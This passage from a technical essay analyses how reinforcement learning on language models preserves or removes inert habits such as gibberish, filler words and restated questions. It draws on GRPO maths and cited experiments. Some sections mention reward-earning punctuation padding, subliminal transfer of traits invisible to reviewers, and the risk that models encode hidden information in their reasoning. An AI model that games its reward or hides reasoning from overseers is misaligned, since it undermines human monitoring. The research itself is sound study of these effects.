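The reasoning text got worse in some cases. On a task about rotating and cropping matrices, accuracy improved while the reasoning became a vague plan with no intermediate results. Similarly, unused organs tend to degenerate over generations because selection no longer removes mutations that damage them. A policy has no mutations, but drift and updates to shared parameters can degrade text that doesn't affect the reward.

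Reasoning can help with a task even when the model's reasoning text does not affect its answer. For eight tasks where causal importance was near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger one, without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without this step. Accuracy had leveled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The original model had apparently not sampled useful reasoning often enough for training to reinforce it.

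### Gibberish in successful rollouts

None of this shows that training makes useless text more common. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's Code World Model team, gives the most direct account of such an increase. It reports that gibberish usually lowers rewards and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later as training reinforces some successful rollouts that contain it. This happened especially on software-engineering tasks, where a rollout could run to 128 turns.

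To stop the gibberish, the team discarded every rollout containing a rare token that the model had given a probability below about one in 950,000. The gibberish stopped increasing, although the other rollouts stayed in training. It therefore seems to have spread through credit given to the gibberish rollouts themselves. If it had spread mainly by sharing parameters with useful text, updates on the remaining rollouts should have kept increasing it.

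The team's explanation is incomplete, since training also discourages gibberish when it appears in failed rollouts. For gibberish to become more common on average, it must have helped slightly, been favored by some bias in the algorithm, or increased by chance. Division by length can't be the bias, because the team had removed it from GRPO. Old data might be, since training accepted rollouts from policies up to 100 steps out of date. To test whether gibberish helped, researchers could take a rollout at the point where gibberish begins, continue it many times with and without the gibberish, and compare the success rates.

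*CWM* also describes removing math problems that the model had solved without reasoning in all 32 attempts, partly to avoid reinforcing bad reasoning that happened to precede a memorized answer. When the team collected successful software rollouts for fine-tuning, it favored those without tool errors, because reinforcement learning had not stopped the model from making editing mistakes. An outcome reward does little to discourage mistakes that the model can fix a few turns later.

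In experiments posted on a forum, researchers used GRPO to train small models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on grade-school math problems. When they sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.5 and added a small bonus for spreading probability more evenly, accuracy rose or held steady in several runs while nonsense words became more common in the text. With a temperature of 1.3 or no bonus, they saw little or no nonsense on these problems.

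The reasoning between the nonsense words remained readable, and the models seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense. Once a model ignores nonsense, it doesn't make the answer worse, so the reward no longer discourages it.

The same odd words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate," turned up in independent runs. Drift alone should favor different words in different runs, so either something pushed toward these words or the starting model already made them more likely than other nonsense.

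In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for moving away from their original probabilities. The models often solved the problem normally and then added a long tail of repeated punctuation. The punctuation didn't help produce the answer, but it earned reward directly, as the goblins did.

### What illegible text contributes

Some released models also produce gibberish in their reasoning. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on difficult science questions. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave readable answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was much more legible.

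To find out whether the illegible text affected the answer, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer at once. Accuracy fell by 53%. (Jose's forum summary instead gives a 36% increase in wrong answers. The two figures would agree if about 40% of the answers had been right at first.) But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later, so some of the loss may come from removing that instead. A fairer test would also cut readable reasoning at the same points and compare the losses.

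Resampling gave a less dramatic result. Jose had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether legibility correlated with success among answers to the same question. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, and it averaged 0.061, which is practically zero. Training makes a similar comparison within each group of rollouts, so if the same held during training, the reward would have done little to increase or decrease illegibility. The two tests are compatible, because illegible text may contribute something to the answer that readable text could have contributed equally well.

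Some of the gibberish did not come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

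Jose accepted that badly configured hosting had contaminated the results. Jose thought the Qwen models, including QwQ, were less affected, but was not confident of this. The measurements that gave 53% and 0.061 therefore need to be repeated on a setup that someone has checked.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Text that looks useless may carry information in a form that readers miss. Its length may also help, because a model does a limited amount of computation per token and a longer text gives it more steps before it must answer. Or the text may have no effect, either because the model no longer needs it or because it never helped and was reinforced only for appearing alongside text that did. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

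| The text... | Delete it | Replace it with filler | Compare rollouts on one prompt | Track it during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **carries hidden information** | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Content matters | Effect persists |
| **only adds computation** | Accuracy falls | Little change | Length matters, wording doesn't | Effect persists |
| **was once useful** | Little change | Little change | No link with success | Effect fades, text stays |
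| **was always a passenger** | Little change | Little change | No link if earlier choices match | Never had an effect |

The most common way to test whether reasoning text affects the answer is to delete some of it and see if the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps of open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. Deletion can't determine whether those steps were ever useful.

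The best evidence that reasoning text can help by adding computation comes from experiments that replace the text. Quanta Magazine describes work from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam et al. (2026) trained models from scratch on problems paired with unrelated reasoning. These models did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised solution accuracy without making the reasoning more valid.

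The models in *Beyond Semantics* could adapt to the mismatched text throughout training. The loan model was trained with reasoning that fitted the application, and when Arditi and colleagues gave it reasoning that didn't fit, it mostly followed that reasoning. So a model can work with meaningless text if it was trained on it, even though another model depends on what its text means.

A later stage of training can also produce such text. In a forum discussion, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 attributed its long repetitions of words such as "disclaim" mostly to safety training after the main reinforcement learning, though some words had already drifted from their usual meanings before that. Comparing versions of a model saved before and after each stage would show which stage was responsible.

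Researchers could also use saved versions of the model to tell leftovers from passengers. For each version, they would record how often a phrase appears, then continue the same rollouts with and without it and measure the difference in success. For a leftover, the difference would start out positive and shrink to zero in later versions while the phrase stayed common, whereas for a passenger it would be zero in every version. Yu and colleagues come closest to this, but their score covers the whole chain of thought rather than individual phrases.

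A length penalty offers a rougher test, because it steadily favors removing text that doesn't affect the answer. A commenter on Biddulph's post expected such a penalty to remove most of this text. Biddulph largely agreed, but advised against the penalty because it could also teach a model to pack hidden information into fewer words. The forum experiments included a version of this test, in which a model lost reward for missing a target length. With a target of 500 tokens, it solved 88.8% of the problems, sometimes inventing a second problem to fill the space. With a target of 10, it still wrote about 270 tokens and solved 86.5%. In another run, the researchers shortened the text to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, so most of the remaining text was probably contributing to the answers.

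## Habits present in nearly every rollout

Suppose a model opens 99% of its solutions by restating the question, and restating lowers its success rate by five percentage points, perhaps because the model sometimes copies a number wrongly. The expected push on a habit is q(1 - q) times the difference it makes to success, where q is the fraction of rollouts that contain the habit. Here q(1 - q) is only about 0.01, so a reward for correct answers discourages restating only weakly. As q approaches 1, the push shrinks to zero whether the habit helps or harms.

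To see why, take a group of 16 rollouts that all restate the question. Each has a score of 1 - q, so the group's contribution to the habit's log-odds is 1 - q times the average advantage. That average is zero, because the baseline is the group's own average reward. The group contributes exactly nothing, even if half of its rollouts failed because of the restatement. (Dividing by length would leave a small remainder, but one unrelated to the harm the habit does.)

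### Too few rollouts without the habit

When about half the rollouts succeed, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over N rollouts, the chance spread of the push is 0.5 × √(q(1 - q)/N), while the expected push is 0.05 × q(1 - q). The expected push is twice the spread when N is 400/(q(1 - q)).

| Rollouts with the habit | Rollouts needed | Of these, without the habit | Groups of 16 with no rollout lacking it |
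|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 | 800 | almost none |
| 90% | about 4,400 | 444 | 19% |
| 99% | about 40,000 | 404 | 85% |
| 99.9% | about 400,000 | 400 | 98% |

Training needs at least 400 rollouts without the habit, so it has to sample more when such rollouts are rarer. If 99% of rollouts have the habit, it needs about 40,000 in total. At 2,048 rollouts per update, that takes only about 20 updates, so a long run would still get a fairly reliable signal.

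Acting on the signal takes much longer. The push on the log-odds is proportional to q(1 - q), and a small change in the log-odds changes q by that same factor again. The frequency therefore falls in proportion to the square of q(1 - q), as in the equation that Rad and colleagues derive. In a model with one parameter for this choice, it falls about 640 times more slowly at 99% than at 50%. (Adam would narrow the gap somewhat, because it enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients.)

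Reducing a habit from 99% of rollouts to 50% takes an ηT of about 2,160. In the two-choice model, raising the better strategy from 20% to 99% took only 574. The drop from 99% to 90% accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the 2,160, so anything that briefly made the habit less common could save most of the time.

Natural selection is better than gradient averaging at reducing traits that are already common. In an asexual population where carriers of a variant leave 5% fewer offspring, the variant's odds fall by 5% every generation, however common it is. Its frequency falls about 25 times more slowly at 99% than at 50%, compared with 640 times more slowly under gradient averaging.

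If every chromosome carries the variant, there is no alternative for selection to favor. Recombination can't help either, because each exchange replaces one copy of the variant with another. The linkage disequilibrium, D, is zero because P(AB) equals P(B) when P(A) = 1. Causal inference has the same limit, and statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that both treatment and control can occur.

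A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, but the sampling program can raise it to 1. Some programs keep only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. An alternative with a probability of 1% would then never appear.

The relevant q is the one at the point where the model makes the choice, which can differ greatly from the share of rollouts that contain the habit. A model with 20 chances to write "wait," each taken with probability 0.3, will use the word in 99.9% of its rollouts. But at each chance it writes something else 70% of the time, so training has plenty of comparisons. Conversely, a model that always restates geometry problems and never restates algebra problems may do so in half of all its rollouts, but no group contains both rollouts that restate the problem and rollouts that don't.

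### Changes from other parts of training

Shared parameters can still change how often a habit appears when the reward no longer affects it directly. In the earlier formula, the push from a useful choice elsewhere in the text is K × p(1 - p)Δ, which doesn't contain q. If that push lowers the log-odds of the restatement by 2, the restatement's frequency falls from 99% to 93%. The same change would lower a habit's frequency from 50% to 12%.

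Later parts of the rollout can also come to depend on the habit. Suppose restating the question has no effect at first, and the model succeeds 60% of the time with or without it. Nearly every rollout contains a restatement, so the model learns to take its numbers from there instead of from the question. Its success rate rises to 80% with the restatement and stays at 60% without it. Removing the habit would now lower accuracy by 20 points, although the model could perhaps have learned to do equally well without it. The MET2 mutation in the yeast experiment became useful in a similar way.

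A commenter on the forum experiments with nonsense words expected that, if gibberish appears in the rollouts anyway, a model that sometimes makes use of it would earn at least as much reward as one that never does.

Removing a habit from a trained model shows how much the model depends on it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped reasoning models from writing words such as "wait," "hmm" and "however." The habit evidently contributed little to the answers of QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Without it, the model's accuracy on three sets of competition math problems changed by between -2 and +4 points, and its solutions became 16% to 31% shorter.

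Without words such as "wait," smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned by imitating other models, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Qwen3-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, changed by only about two points on each. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitation makes a model more dependent on these words. That is plausible, because a model that practices on its own rollouts has sometimes had to continue without them. But the imitation-trained models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so their size may also explain the losses. The models could still check their work in other words, and some did.

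*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more selective test, which blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability. These tend to be places where it would only confirm what the model has already written. With a cutoff of up to 0.3, accuracy held up and the solutions became shorter. Training had plenty of rollouts with and without "wait" to compare at these points, so these uses probably survived because they made no difference to the reward. Training could hardly evaluate the high-probability uses, and the test doesn't show what they contribute.

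### Passing the habit to the next model

A model's habits can pass to later models through training data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful answers or reasoning, and add them to the training data of later models. A new model trained mostly on human writing might seldom restate questions, but it would learn to from examples in which the earlier model did.

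Keeping only the successful rollouts barely filters out the habit. If rollouts with the restatement succeed 50% of the time and those without it 55%, the restatement appears in 99% of all rollouts and 98.9% of the successful ones. If a developer repeated this process, and each model exactly matched the previous model's successes, it would take about 48 generations to bring the habit down to 50%. OpenAI's goblins probably spread through reused outputs too, although in that case the reward also favored the habit.

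Some traits may pass to a new model without appearing in the training text, an effect called subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) prompted a teacher model to love an animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The transfer occurred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a developer who read the examples would not have noticed the problem.

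How far this applies to ordinary training is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. A model can learn a visible habit such as the restatement directly from the examples, without a hidden channel.

Forethought expects that companies can overcome this kind of inheritance fairly easily when a behavior is narrow and easy to notice, because they can write training examples that counter it. General attitudes and goals may be much harder to change. That seems right, but companies have to notice a habit before they can counter it, and people may well stop noticing a phrase that appears in every solution.

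### Sampling at a higher temperature

The simplest way to get more rollouts without the habit is to raise the sampling temperature, which divides the log-odds of each choice. The table shows the effect on a habit whose stored probability is 99% or 99.9%.

| Temperature | Omits a 99% habit | Omits a 99.9% habit | Groups of 16 with no omission (99% habit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.001% | 99% |
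| 1.0 | 1% | 0.1% | 85% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 48% |

This is like raising the mutation rate, which also introduces changes whether or not they help. But the rates are very different. A given letter of human DNA changes roughly once in 100 million copies, while even a model that shows a habit in 99.9% of rollouts omits it once in a thousand.

But raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more common, including mistakes. If a solution has 1,000 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of a fatal slip at a temperature of 1, about 37% of solutions avoid every slip. At 1.2, each slip becomes about three times as likely, and only 4% of solutions avoid them all. Real models can correct many of their mistakes, so the actual loss is smaller.

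Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA. At 0.6, training soon became unstable, and both the reward and the AIME 2024 score declined. At 1.2, the reward started lower but eventually exceeded that of the 0.6 run. The higher temperature also worked better late in training, though a strong model might be expected to need less exploration. Entropy still fell steadily, so the higher temperature delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

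Other experiments show that the temperature can also be too high. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 gave worse results than 1.0 when training a model to write code, but that high temperatures can make entropy grow out of control. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests adjusting the temperature until the entropy of the sampled text is about 0.3. The right temperature for a model's overall accuracy may be too low to test a particular habit.

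Temperature also can't remove an inert habit, because the expected push stays at zero however many rollouts omit it.

### Rewarding entropy

An entropy bonus of strength ε, described earlier as a remedy for drift, does push an inert habit down. For a yes-or-no choice with log-odds z, the expected push becomes

q(1 - q) × (Δ - εz)

where Δ is the habit's effect on success. At q = 0.99, z is about 4.6, so a bonus with ε = 0.001 works like a loss of about half a percentage point in the success rate. But the factor q(1 - q) is still there, so the bonus is also slow to change a habit that is almost universal.

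A larger bonus starts to make useful choices less frequent. The push stops when z reaches Δ/ε. With ε = 0.05, a choice worth 20 points settles at about 98%, and one worth one point settles at 55%, close to chance.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar make the corresponding calculation for whole solutions. With an entropy bonus alone, each wrong solution ends up with about exp(-1/ε) times the probability of a correct one, or about 0.000045 times for ε = 0.1. But a language model can write very many wrong solutions. If there were 100,000 for each correct one, the model would produce wrong solutions about 4.5 times as often as correct ones. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose adding a penalty for concentrating on correct solutions that resemble one another, which would favor different methods over different wordings of one method.

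The entropy bonus is hard to set. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes results as very sensitive to its strength. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a bonus raised entropy during training as intended, but after 1,500 steps entropy spiked and training became unstable. Liu and colleagues switched the bonus on and off to keep entropy near a target. This kept entropy from collapsing, but the target then needed careful tuning. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) finds that performance first improves and then worsens as entropy increases.

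### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a strength τ times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the policy that best balances reward and penalty:

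π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(V(a)/τ)

Here π₀ is the reference model and V(a) is the average reward of action a. An inert habit has the same V as its absence, so in the best policy its odds equal those in the reference model. If the policy restates 99% of questions, the penalty pulls that rate back toward 10% when the reference model restates 10% of them, but keeps it at 99% when the reference model also restates 99%. With τ = 0.05, even a habit that lowers the average reward by five points would settle at 97% instead of disappearing if the reference model had it 99% of the time.

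If the reference model never omits the habit, the policy cannot learn to omit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty prevents the policy from giving positive probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model.

This also makes the choice of reference model important. Liu and colleagues periodically replaced theirs with a recent copy of the policy, because the original had begun to hold back useful changes. The replacements helped training recover after scores had dropped. But if a useless habit had become common by then, the penalty would have discouraged the policy from dropping it. They tracked overall scores and entropy, not individual habits, so their results don't show whether this happened.

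Even with a good reference model, the penalty does little to preserve alternatives. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that it discourages a policy from writing what the reference model rarely writes, but not from dropping what the reference model often writes. If the reference model restates half of all questions, a policy that always restates them incurs a divergence of only about 0.69 for that choice. In *ARMOR*'s experiments, models could collapse onto a few shortcuts without much penalty, while a very strong penalty discouraged every kind of change.

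*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy in training. The penalty is more likely to help when the reference model is already capable.

Averaging over the reference model's text instead of the policy's own makes the push on the habit's log-odds proportional to r - q, where r is the habit's frequency in the reference model and q is its frequency in the policy. With r = 0.1 and q = 0.99, that is -0.89, and the push does not fade as q approaches 1. The formula that many GRPO programs use to estimate the ordinary penalty can produce the same push on average, but nearly all of it comes from the rare rollouts that omit the habit. Training on the reference model's text resembles migration, in which individuals from elsewhere bring back a variant that the local population has lost.

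### Changing the prompts

A developer can also vary the instructions. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 8,500 math problems using 13 prompt templates, or 35 for one of the models. Depending on the template, the model was told to reason between special tags, reason in free form, or explicitly check its work. The program chose a template at random for each question and rewarded the model both for following the template's format and for getting the right answer.

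The table gives average scores on five sets of math problems. DAPO is the GRPO variant mentioned earlier.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Varied templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

The models trained on varied templates also kept improving for longer before their performance collapsed. The scores come from saved versions that did especially well on these tests, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works, though the other methods may have had the same advantage.

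Lu and colleagues explain the benefit with an averaging argument much like the optimists'. They divide the gradient under each template into a part shared by all the templates and a part specific to that template. The specific parts tend to cancel when the program averages over many templates. But a habit that appears under every template belongs to the shared part, so averaging doesn't remove it. For the restatement to vary, some templates would have to discourage it.

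Without a reward for following the format, the models didn't follow the instructions, and their performance still collapsed early. Varied prompts therefore don't guarantee varied rollouts.

What the model can learn from this variety is also limited, because the advantages never compare one template with another. All the rollouts in a group share a template, and the baseline is the group's average reward. If solutions without a restatement do better, that only raises the baseline of the groups whose template discourages restating. The model does get practice at solving problems without the habit, which should make it less dependent on it.

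### Asking for the unwanted habit

Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* recommend nearly the opposite, which is to ask for the unwanted habit during training. In one of them, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish," the models learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

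Averaging could not have separated these two habits, since every example had both. The instruction worked because with it, the model was already likely to show one of them. When a model learns to imitate an example that contains a habit, the gradient on the habit's log-odds is 1 - q, where q is the probability that the model would show the habit anyway. If the model would write Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it, the instruction reduces the gradient from 0.99 to 0.01. A q near 1 also keeps reinforcement learning from removing a habit that is present in nearly every rollout.

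*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that such requests reduced the learning of unwanted behavior in four settings without much loss of the desired skills. Instructions that brought out the behavior more strongly before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it, as the calculation predicts.

These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so inoculation is best suited to stopping a habit from passing to the next model. A developer could add "Restate the question first" to the prompts of the reused solutions, and the new model should learn to solve the problems while being less likely to restate them unasked. Tan and colleagues report that inoculation also reduced subliminal learning. Inoculation would not remove the habit from the original model, which restates questions without any instruction, and someone must have identified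 the habit before the method can be used.

### Penalizing the habit

The training program can penalize a habit directly by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the habit appears, as Yang and colleagues did for unneeded searches. This resembles selective breeding, which also needs variation to work. If all 16 rollouts in a group restate the question, they all lose the same amount, and subtracting the baseline cancels the penalty. Lu and colleagues rely on this when they give every rollout under a free-form template a constant format reward, which has no effect on the update.

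A penalty still helps a great deal if the model sometimes omits the habit. With a penalty of 0.5, restating lowers the reward by 0.55 instead of 0.05. At q = 0.99, a reliable push against the habit needs about 330 rollouts instead of 40,000, and reducing its frequency from 99% to 50% takes an ηT of about 200 instead of 2,160.

Training can quickly remove a common habit when the reward strongly opposes it, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Before training, their model consistently put its answers to logic puzzles in a box, although the prompt asked for answer tags, so it scored poorly even on simple arithmetic. After training, it did well on these easier puzzles. A correct answer in the wrong format presumably earned nothing, so the rare rollouts with the right tags had a very large advantage. The training program also discarded groups in which every rollout failed, which made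 these rare rollouts count for more.

The same model later began repeating its answers without stopping. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for responses that did not end properly, and responses became somewhat shorter.

A program can easily detect a missing end marker or the wrong tags. Detecting a vaguer habit, such as needless reassurance, requires a judge, and training can also reinforce the judge's mistakes.

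### Supplying rollouts without the habit

If the policy rarely omits the habit, the training program can prevent it in half the rollouts, for example by blocking the words, as Wang and colleagues did. Every group then contains rollouts with and without the habit to compare. Geneticists do much the same when they delete a gene that every member of a population carries.

The result depends on how the program weights these rollouts. If it corrects for the policy omitting the habit only 1% of the time, the expected push is still 0.05 × q(1 - q), but there is less noise, so 1,600 rollouts are enough for a reliable signal at any q. If it skips the correction at this one choice and treats the omissions as the policy's own, the push is a quarter of the difference in success rates, as it would be for a habit at 50%. The log-odds then fall at a steady rate, and a habit that lowers the success rate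 by five percentage points goes from 99% to 50% in an ηT of about 370.

An inert habit gets no push on average, even without the correction. Comparing rollouts with and without a habit is also misleading at first if the model has come to depend on it. Rollouts without the habit then do worse because the model has had little practice at continuing from such text, so the early updates reinforce the habit. The distilled Qwen3 models, which lost 12 points without "wait," might respond this way. To measure the habit's actual value, the developer would have to train the model for a while only on the continuations, without changing the habit's own probability, and then compare the success rates again.

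Fine-tuning the model to imitate solutions that omit the restatement avoids the comparison. Each such example pushes the habit's log-odds down by q, which is largest when the habit is most common. If all the examples are of this kind, going from 99% to 50% takes an ηT of about 5.6. Fine-tuning also works on inert habits. This is presumably why Forethought expects narrow, visible behaviors to be easy to reverse.

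The developer can get those solutions by editing the model's own, which keeps most of their other habits, or by taking them from people or other models, which brings in new habits. Similarly, a migrant brings whole chromosomes into a population, not only the variant it had lost. A model that learns from another model's solutions could stop restating questions but pick up that model's stock phrases. If the imported solutions are only part of the training data, those phrases will at least start out in only some rollouts, so later training can compare rollouts with and without them.
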